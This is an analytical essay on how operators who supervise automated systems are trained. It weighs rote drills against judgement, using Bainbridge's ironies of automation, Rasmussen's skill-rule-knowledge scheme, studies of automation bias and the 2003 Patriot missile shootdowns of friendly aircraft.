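# Rote drills, judgement and cognitive off-loading in the training of operators who supervise automated systems

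## What operators of automated systems do and how they are trained

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a computer that controls a process, instead of controlling the process directly. Pilots flying on autopilot work this way, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants and air-defence missile units. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back with a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe an operator's dealings with a computer in much the same terms.

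An everyday example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing of the door. The machinery does nearly everything else. A nuclear power station works in a similar way, with far more at stake. In an extreme abnormality, electronic triggers automatically insert the boron rods and start the high-pressure coolant. The operators then take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

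The idea came out of space flight, where a command from the ground can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft. Nobody can steer by hand across such a delay, so the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and computers on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces how the same division reached air defence. Early gun crews looked and listened for aircraft and fired at whatever threatened them. The missile systems that followed needed more coordination, and the Army brought in computers to provide it. One of these, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should engage which threat and, if the operators allowed it, also generated the battle commands.

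Operators in that position act much less than a gun crew did. They watch a display, work out whether it matches what is actually in the sky, and override the computer where it does not. In the debate about operator training, judgement means the ability to tell whether the automation's output fits the actual situation and to choose a suitable action when it does not.

An operator's room for judgement depends on the system's design. Hawley and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. At one of two similar steps in the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a set time, so an operator's inattention no longer keeps the system from acting.

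Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan also lists diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves a separate entry because an operator who notices that something is wrong may not know what it is.

### The ironies of automation

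In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this division of labour is awkward because designers who think the operator is unreliable try to remove him, but can do so only from tasks they know how to automate. He is left with a possibly arbitrary collection of other tasks, including taking over when the automatic control fails. Automating the easy parts of the job therefore removes the practice that would have prepared him for the hard parts.

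Her example is a change in the output of a process plant. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. The experienced operator's timing fades if he spends his days watching a computer do the job. When he has to take over, he may make the output swing as a novice would, and then he cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own adjustments. By then something has probably gone wrong already and the process needs unusual actions, so he ought to be more skilled than average.

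Knowledge suffers too, because people easily retrieve what they use often. Bainbridge held that useful knowledge of a process develops only when operators apply it and see the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never have the chance to acquire those skills. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a sense of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

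Watching the machine can be as hard as taking over from it. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

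Most of this is argument. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, but her argument applies wherever a machine handles the ordinary cases and a person must handle the others.

### Drills, scenarios and simulators

A very reliable system, which seldom needs its operators, may therefore need the largest investment in training them. Bainbridge called this perhaps the final irony. It is harder to decide what the training should consist of.

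*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets out the textbook training method. Trainers specify what the operator must be able to do and break it down until they reach skills the trainee already has. They then devise situations that require each component, and the trainee practises with feedback, starting with the smallest components. Some components are naturally taught by rote drill, in which the trainee repeats a fixed sequence of actions in response to a known cue until it is fast and reliable. Setting up a missile system can be taught this way because the steps come in a fixed order, clear rules govern any branch, and an instructor can mark the result by time and errors.

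In an air battle, what the crew sees determines which task comes next, and different sequences of tasks can lead to the same outcome. Hawley and colleagues observed that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle. For this part of the job, they wanted trainers to build the curriculum out of simulated scenarios, with an expert present to explain why each decision was good or bad. They were describing US Army air defence in the mid-2000s, and airlines or power companies may not train people in the same way.

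Bainbridge saw a use for heavily practised responses. When a failure develops quickly, though not within seconds, an operator who has rehearsed the response on a realistic simulator can gain time. This works only if the trainers understand the system's failures well enough to have covered every category, and nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so employers count on operators to fill the gaps, and she found it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole discipline of fitting work to people, arguing that the discipline's usual tools, including procedures and training, treat variation in human performance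 as a liability, although few of them would work without it.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels of behaviour in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). The distinction helps to show what drills can and cannot teach. He illustrated all three levels with one instrument, a meter that shows the flow through a pipe with a valve.

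Rasmussen distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and an operator watching a meter on a pipe with a valve may show all three. When the needle drifts from the value he wants to hold, he keeps bringing it back with no more conscious thought than a cyclist gives to balance. This is skill-based behaviour. If the valve is shut and the needle is not where it should be for a shut valve, he follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. This is rule-based behaviour, because he recognises a condition and carries out the action that goes with it, and he need not ask why the needle was off. If the needle then returns to the same wrong place, he has no rule left to apply. He has to think about what the pipe, the valve and the meter do and what could produce such a reading, and he may suspect a leak. This is knowledge-based behaviour.

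A gauge looks the same whether an operator is applying a rule or reasoning about a leak, and Rasmussen thought it was difficult to shift from applying rules to reasoning. He quoted testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another recalled that the crew was "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although no procedure existed for their situation.

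The levels are less separate in practice. An experienced operator may do automatically what a beginner does by consciously following a rule, and one job can involve all three levels at once. Still, as a rough guide to automation, the scheme fits Bainbridge's argument well. Hawley and colleagues applied it to air defence in 2005, assigning most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work to the computer and keeping the knowledge-based work for people. Rote drills train the skill-based and rule-based levels.

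To reason about the leak, the operator needs a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets him explain and predict its behaviour. If he knows that a shut valve should stop the flow, he can see that a persistent reading is odd and think of causes. An operator who has learned only to recalibrate when a reading is wrong will manage as long as recalibrating works. Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that trainees form mental models whether or not anyone teaches them, and that the ones they form for themselves may be wrong.

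Psychologists use the word transfer for the application of training to new circumstances. Near transfer is applying training to situations like those practised, and far transfer is applying it to situations that were not practised. Suppose a trainee has learned to recognise a dozen faults from the pattern of readings on a control panel. Spotting one of these practised faults when the plant is running at a slightly different load is near transfer. Diagnosing a novel fault, one whose pattern no instructor has shown him, is far transfer. Bainbridge, citing earlier research on fault diagnosis, wrote that simple pictures of a panel are enough to teach some kinds of fault detection, but that training in recognition alone does not prepare people for unknown faults or for choosing what to do about them.

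### Complacency and bias

An operator with a sound mental model may still not use it, because the machine appears to be handling the task. Automation complacency is checking an automated function less often than its reliability warrants. A plant operator who stops checking a pressure reading because the controller has held it steady for months is complacent if the controller fails often enough to justify checking. Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, as when a doctor accepts a diagnostic program's answer without examining the scan.

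Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates this with driver assistance. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not step in. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, such as following a navigation system's instructions to turn into a closed road.

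Skitka measured both in a laboratory and reported the results to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that all the other instruments were always right.

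The aid gave no prompt six times when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. Six other times, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all of them.

Still, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84 for those without it, so relying on it was reasonable. They also underestimated its accuracy, putting it at around 81 per cent when it was about 94 per cent. An exaggerated opinion of the aid therefore does not seem to explain why they followed its bad directives. These were students with ten minutes of practice, and the size of the effect may be quite different in professional crews. However, *Complacency and bias in human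 use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both effects, found them in experts as well as beginners and attributed them largely to the way people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one.

### The claim about rote drills

Critics of operator training argue that people who learn their work by rote drill do not acquire the judgement to tell when the automation is wrong, and so they let it decide. The critics take their terms from the Army board that investigated the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and faulted the crews' training for stressing "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". In their view, drills encourage cognitive off-loading, which means using an external aid for mental work that one would otherwise do oneself.

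Whether drilled operators can cope with unfamiliar faults is a separate question from whether drills make them rely more on automation. In Skitka's experiment, the students without an aid missed almost nothing, so the task was well within the abilities of people with that much practice. The students with the aid had the same practice and the same gauges, but they still missed events and followed bad directives. The operators at Three Mile Island had the opposite problem. They were at a loss because no procedure fitted, and no computer was recommending decisions to them. Proof that drills leave people helpless before a novel fault would therefore not prove that drills make them defer to the machine.

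## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the criticism of rote drills

The Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to defend troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The strength of the Army board's criticism of rote drills depends partly on what the crews could see, and on whether the system fired automatically or, if not, who gave the order.

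Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it. On Sheridan's scale, this is the difference between approving a suggestion and vetoing one. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the history of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. The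 Army left the war convinced that it could trust the mode.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence summarised the Royal Air Force inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards it. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path happened to fit the computer's criteria for such a missile, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq.

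The crew had few ways to check. They could interrogate the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but they got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

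The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, and both airmen died. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

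The board also wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew had no direct link to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This fits the board's account of a crew deciding whether to shoot. If the crew did confirm the engagement, they made a commission error. Hawley does not distinguish between semi-automatic and automatic engagements, and he traces both shootdowns to the Army's embrace of the automatic mode.

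### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. They had Patriot units switch their launchers to standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Once a launcher went back to ready, the computer could fire it automatically.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 across central Iraq, back to his carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, whose staff accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that it was aimed at them. Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described the operators at all three sites as "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile.

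There was no missile. Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars' pulses could produce false missile tracks when the radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The second battery's report would then have added nothing to the first, because the same interference could have misled both. CBS-11 (2004) reported that Patriot radars had produced hundreds of false missile tracks.

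According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement and decide later whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified a track as a ballistic missile. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. Hawley thought that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and, because there was no ballistic missile to find, locked on to the F/A-18.

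Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the Army board of inquiry held that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The crew also had very little time. White's father said the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted NBC News story. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

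The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's identification and chose to fire. The tactical director also accepted a false identification, but he meant to decide himself whether to fire and did not understand that his order would allow an automatic launch. More willingness to question the computer might have helped both. The director also needed a better mental model of the system, because he could not guard against a launch he did not expect.

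### What the investigators said about training

The Army board criticised the rote drills in Patriot training. Hawley and colleagues quote its remark that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley added that the board had also criticised the system's developers and users for their "blind faith in technology".

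A panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board (2005), put more weight on equipment. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the various air-defence systems shared too little information. It also judged Patriot's way of operating poorly suited to the war. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually. The panel wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Its full report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote its recommendation that crews practise on complex scenarios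 containing "unbriefed surprises".

Hawley's team started work in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence school, became worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. It concluded that Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to oversee the result, and that the crews had relied on the automation uncritically. In 2011, Hawley wrote that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged, and that the roots of the problem lay in decisions that engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

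In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about automated air defence, and a member of the investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. That is good evidence for his general diagnosis but weaker evidence about drills, because the paper summarised research on people and automation in general, and anyone who accepted that research might have expected trouble from well-trained crews too.

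### Drilling the wrong part of the job

None of the investigators objected to drills as such. Hawley and colleagues accepted them for setting up a battery, but complained that the Army taught air battle operations (identifying and engaging targets) in much the same way.

In the Tornado engagement, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply and carried out the approved response quickly and within the rules. An instructor marking a drill could hardly have faulted them, but they lacked a reason to doubt the symbol. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, descending towards a nearby base, could produce exactly the same display, and a crew that knew this might have held its fire for a few more seconds. In Rasmussen's terms, the crew applied a rule in a situation that called for reasoning about what had produced the display.

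The Army's method of certifying crews hid this weakness. Hawley wrote in 2017 that executing drills successfully had become the working measure of an operator's readiness to join a unit's crew rotation. A crew could therefore pass every check and believe itself ready for combat without having faced an ambiguous track.

Hawley and colleagues found that US crews also had much less preparation than people in comparable jobs, namely Israeli Patriot officers and the American air traffic controllers who direct aircraft between airports.

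| Operator | Time to qualify | How the operator spends it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit, at first as an assistant |
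| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and the Israeli total includes a general officers' course and much ordinary service. The gap is still large without that course and service. Israeli officers spend about a year on air-defence courses alone, while a US enlisted operator gets less than ten weeks of instruction in air battle operations. Hawley and colleagues also cited an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become even an entry-level expert in a complex skill.

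They did not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers trained for the right length of time, and they gave no figures on how often either group makes serious mistakes. The training differed in kind as well as in length. Israeli trainees practised on simulations, took regular hands-on examinations after they qualified, and came off alert duty if they failed one. It is therefore fair to conclude that the US Army prepared its crews hastily, but this comparison cannot show whether more months of the same drills would have helped.

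### Did the drills cause the shootdowns?

The two Patriot shootdowns do not make a strong case against drills, because several things went wrong at once. The crews' training was short, their commanders encouraged them to trust the system, and the computer mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. In the F/A-18 case, the automatic mode also turned a preparatory order into a launch. We cannot tell from these shootdowns how much any one factor contributed.

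The Army's training was also much the same for crews that made no such mistake. The Army deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, and their crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, nearly all with clear success. The battery that shot down the Tornado differed from the rest in ways more specific than training, including that it was missing communications equipment and encountered an aircraft whose IFF had failed. Drills may have made all crews more likely to fire in such circumstances, but they do not explain why this battery fired when the others did not.

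The critics also fail to separate how the Army trained its crews from what it taught them. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It called the crew "fully trained" but observed that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. These criticisms concern what the crews were taught. An instructor could use repetitive drills to teach crews to query every unidentified track twice before firing, or varied scenarios to teach them that the computer is always right. If Patriot crews deferred to the computer because the Army told them to, then changing that message might have been enough, even if the drills had stayed the same.

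The F/A-18 case also complicates the criticism of rote drills. Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, though the published summary did not identify which ones. If following them would have prevented the launch, the crew needed to follow routine more reliably at that moment, which drills are good at teaching. The standby arrangement was also only days old, so hardly anyone can have practised it.

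Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor settles the requirements first, then designs, develops and tests the system in order. Operators try the system near the end, when fundamental changes have become slow and expensive. Ding argues that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, upgraded the system in this way and left operators to deal with the consequences. Patriot was well known to have trouble identifying friendly aircraft, and pilots feared flying in the airspace it covered. Testers had discovered that it might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training.

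Ding thinks that even more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. This seems too pessimistic about the Tornado. The British board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, and a crew that knew about the fault would have had a reason to delay. Waiting was also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery's radar, so better training would have made the crew's choice harder without ensuring that they made the right one. But leaving a known fault out of the course was a failure of training, even if the fault came from procurement. Hawley, on whose work Ding draws heavily, blames both training and procurement.

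The Patriot case shows that crews can meet the Army's standard for drills and still be unprepared for an air battle. To show that the drills made crews defer to the computer, researchers would want to compare these crews with others who had trained differently before using a similar system.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy offers the closest thing to such a comparison. Its warships carry Aegis, an air-defence system that, like Patriot, can identify, track and engage targets automatically. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems and found that the Army and Navy used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred people to decide, and several sailors would work on identifying a track even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

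Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army had biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy had biased its crews towards human judgement. In their account, the causes of the Army's bias included rote training, its guidance on the automatic mode and its success with Patriot in 1991. They also linked rote training to cognitive off-loading. The Army board's quoted remarks about drills do not support that link, because they are about the crews' ability to judge, not their reliance on the computer.

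The Army and the Navy differed in their staffing, their guidance and their attitude to the machine, but it is not clear that they differed much in how far they relied on repetition. The Navy manual told sailors to keep training until their actions became "almost second nature", which sounds much like drill. It also told them that if time was short and they had no correct IFF reply, they must assume the contact was an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reached the same conclusion on the same grounds.

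The Navy's preference for human judgement also failed to prevent a much worse accident. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence that an attack was likely that weekend. They reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The official investigators found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing.

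Kahn and colleagues treat the accident as a case of people failing to trust a machine that was right, which would make it the reverse of the Tornado shootdown, where people trusted a mistaken one. However, their statement that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian goes further than the investigators' finding as Ding reports it. Ding's account also suggests that the crew may never have knowingly rejected anything the system showed them. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on scratch pads during a battle. A systems engineer had argued in the 1970s for adding an altitude trend to the display and, by his own account, eventually screamed at his boss about it.

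Some crew members may have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Alternatively, the computer may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Early investigators preferred a psychological explanation, in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the readings to fit.

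On any of these accounts, the Vincennes crew did not fail by letting the computer decide. Disasters of this kind can happen without automation bias, and giving people the final say does not ensure that they understand what they see. We can learn much less about drills from the accident, because the 1991 manual came later and does not show how this crew had trained. The Navy reconsidered its training afterwards, and Hawley and colleagues report that more than ten years of research led it to emphasise adaptive decision-making, the ability to handle situations that no routine covers.

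### What the Army changed

When the U.S. Army published the results of its Patriot investigation in December 2004, it announced changes to hardware, software and tactics. These included satellite radio links to higher headquarters, which the battery that shot down the Tornado had badly needed. The Army announced no change to training, which it described as extensive and highly realistic. Later it added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This served the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the hidden risk of an automatic launch when they returned to ready.

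By 2017 Hawley saw real progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added more checks on decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors taught trainees to query the computer to confirm or refute its identification of a track.

However, courses had not become substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. The Army had not adopted the new training approaches that Hawley and others recommended, and it still moved people to other posts before they could become truly proficient. In his Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley had quoted the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who said after a recent Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

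Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events went off script and operators met situations they had never seen or trained for. This is perhaps the most useful observation in the Patriot record for judging drills, because the Army had already taught these crews to doubt the computer. It suggests that a crew can learn to distrust a machine in general and still not know what to do about a novel fault. The observation is only suggestive, though, because Hawley gave no numbers and the crews were still short of training and experience.

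### More recent shootdowns

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired on two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. Houthi forces had been attacking its carrier group, which had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The first missile hit one jet, and its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Poor training, fatigue, a confusing display or a night under attack can all cause a loss of awareness,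 so this conclusion is not evidence that drills were to blame.

The reported loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is even weaker evidence. Both governments acknowledged friendly fire, but the investigation was still pending when New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* appeared. Many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but anonymous sources cited in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, which would mean that no Patriot crew was involved.

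## What rote drills teach and what judgement requires

Whether the Army board's complaint about "rote drills" is fair depends on what trainees repeat and what they learn by repeating it. Sound training can also involve a lot of repetition, as it does for surgeons, musicians and airline pilots, who practise the same movements many times.

A rote drill makes a fixed response to a known cue fast and reliable. An airline pilot who hears the cabin altitude warning, which means the cabin air is getting too thin, puts on an oxygen mask. He has done this many times in a simulator and does not stop to consider whether he should. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues describe how workplaces traditionally taught such skills in *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*. The apprentice watched a supervisor demonstrate the steps, repeated them while the supervisor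 corrected his mistakes, and kept practising until he reached a set level.

### Other kinds of practice

Deliberate practice, a term from the psychologist Anders Ericsson's research on experts, is a long period of active learning in which people refine their skills under a coach who gives frequent feedback. A drill can be part of it, for instance when a coach makes a pilot repeat the one step he keeps getting wrong. A crew repeating a familiar sequence without a coach is not practising deliberately. Kluge and colleagues treat drill and deliberate practice as closely related, whereas Hawley and colleagues recommended deliberate practice as a remedy for Patriot training that relied too heavily on drills. The difference is partly in wording, since both describe an expert correcting the trainee.

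Hawley's team found that crews in air-defence units spent much of their practice playing through simulated battles without close supervision or much feedback. The team called this free play, as distinct from drill or deliberate practice. They thought it taught the crews little, so a realistic scenario is not automatically better training than a drill.

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. The term refers only to the amount of practice, so it can apply to a pianist's sonata as well as a pilot's drill.

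Operators who follow a written procedure do not have to recall each step, but they still have to find the right procedure. Airlines combine written procedures with recall. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian safety committee KNKT, covers a Lion Air crash and reproduces the airline's instructions for emergencies in a Boeing 737. The pilots first carry out a few actions, called memory items, without the checklist. Once the aircraft is under control, one of them reads the checklist aloud, confirms that they have done the memory items and continues with the remaining steps. According to the instructions, only a few situations need an immediate response, and pilots usually have time to assess what is happening. Pilots normally learn memory items by drill, but a pilot who can recite them has not necessarily practised enough to perform them under pressure.

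### How repetition makes a sequence automatic

A beginner has to think his way through a sequence. He recalls an instruction, finds the control, moves it, checks the result and tries to remember what comes next. This occupies his working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. With repetition, finishing one step comes to prompt the next, and eventually the cue alone is enough to start the series. Psychologists call this change proceduralisation, and Kluge and colleagues identify it as the mechanism behind the benefits of practice. An experienced driver changes gear this way and may struggle to explain to a learner what his feet are doing.

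Frank and Kluge, in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, describe the basic unit of a skill as consisting of what the operator perceives beforehand, the movement he makes, and what he perceives afterwards. An operator filling a tank sees a low level on the screen, opens a valve and checks whether the level rises. An instructor who marks only speed and the order of steps may train the first two parts and neglect the last. His trainees will open the valve promptly but may not notice that it has stuck.

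Automatic steps take up little working memory, so the operator can watch a second tank while he fills the first. He also responds faster because he does not have to decide what to do at each step.

Repetition also helps an operator remember a sequence. Frank and Kluge cite an analysis of many earlier studies which found that people are particularly likely to forget procedures they do not use. They also cite research showing that repetition improves retention both before and after the trainee becomes proficient. This is a good reason to overlearn emergency actions, which an operator may not need for years. Hawley and colleagues warned that people easily forget material they have memorised by rote without a mental model. This is consistent with the research on repetition, because heavy practice can preserve a sequence and understanding may help an operator reconstruct a step he has forgotten.

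### The case for drills

If an airliner loses cabin pressure at cruising height, the pilots may have less than a minute before the lack of oxygen impairs their thinking. They need to put on their masks at once, before trying to diagnose the problem, because judgement is one of the first things they will lose.

Stress has a similar effect in less extreme emergencies. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research which found that emergencies increase pilots' workload and that several competing alarms can narrow their attention. Pilots also get far less practice at emergencies than at ordinary flying. A drilled action needs less attention than an improvised one, so pilots are more likely to still be able to perform it under these conditions. Drills also help a crew work together, because each pilot knows which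 actions the other will take and both can begin without a discussion.

Beginners have a further reason to practise fixed sequences. According to cognitive load theory, novices who face a complex problem with little guidance use up their working memory searching for a solution and have little left for learning. Kluge and colleagues cite reviews that found teaching with little guidance less effective than guided instruction, and evidence that the procedural skills people acquire in training best predict how well they later apply that training.

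This is a strong case for guiding beginners, but a rote drill is only one form of guidance. An instructor can also work through an example and explain each step. The evidence in the reviews came mainly from schools, and it does not show how long an air-defence unit should keep drilling people who already know the basics.

### The parts of judgement

Judgement has no fixed sequence, but it requires an operator to notice that something does not fit, explain it, predict what will happen next and choose what to do.

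The first three correspond closely to what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen in the near future. In an example of hers that KNKT quotes, a warning light comes on during take-off, and the pilot has to work out how serious the problem is and how much runway remains to decide whether to stop. A novice may see the same light as an experienced pilot but be much worse at putting these facts together. Another study that KNKT cites found that experienced pilots spend a significant part of their time anticipating what might happen.

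Operators use their mental models throughout, first to form the expectations that let them notice when something doesn't fit. Frank and Kluge write that an operator in a new situation has to know what to do, how to do it and why things happen. Drills mainly teach the first two.

An operator can fail at one part of judgement while managing the others. The Patriot tactical director in 2003 had a sensible plan but failed to predict what his order would do.

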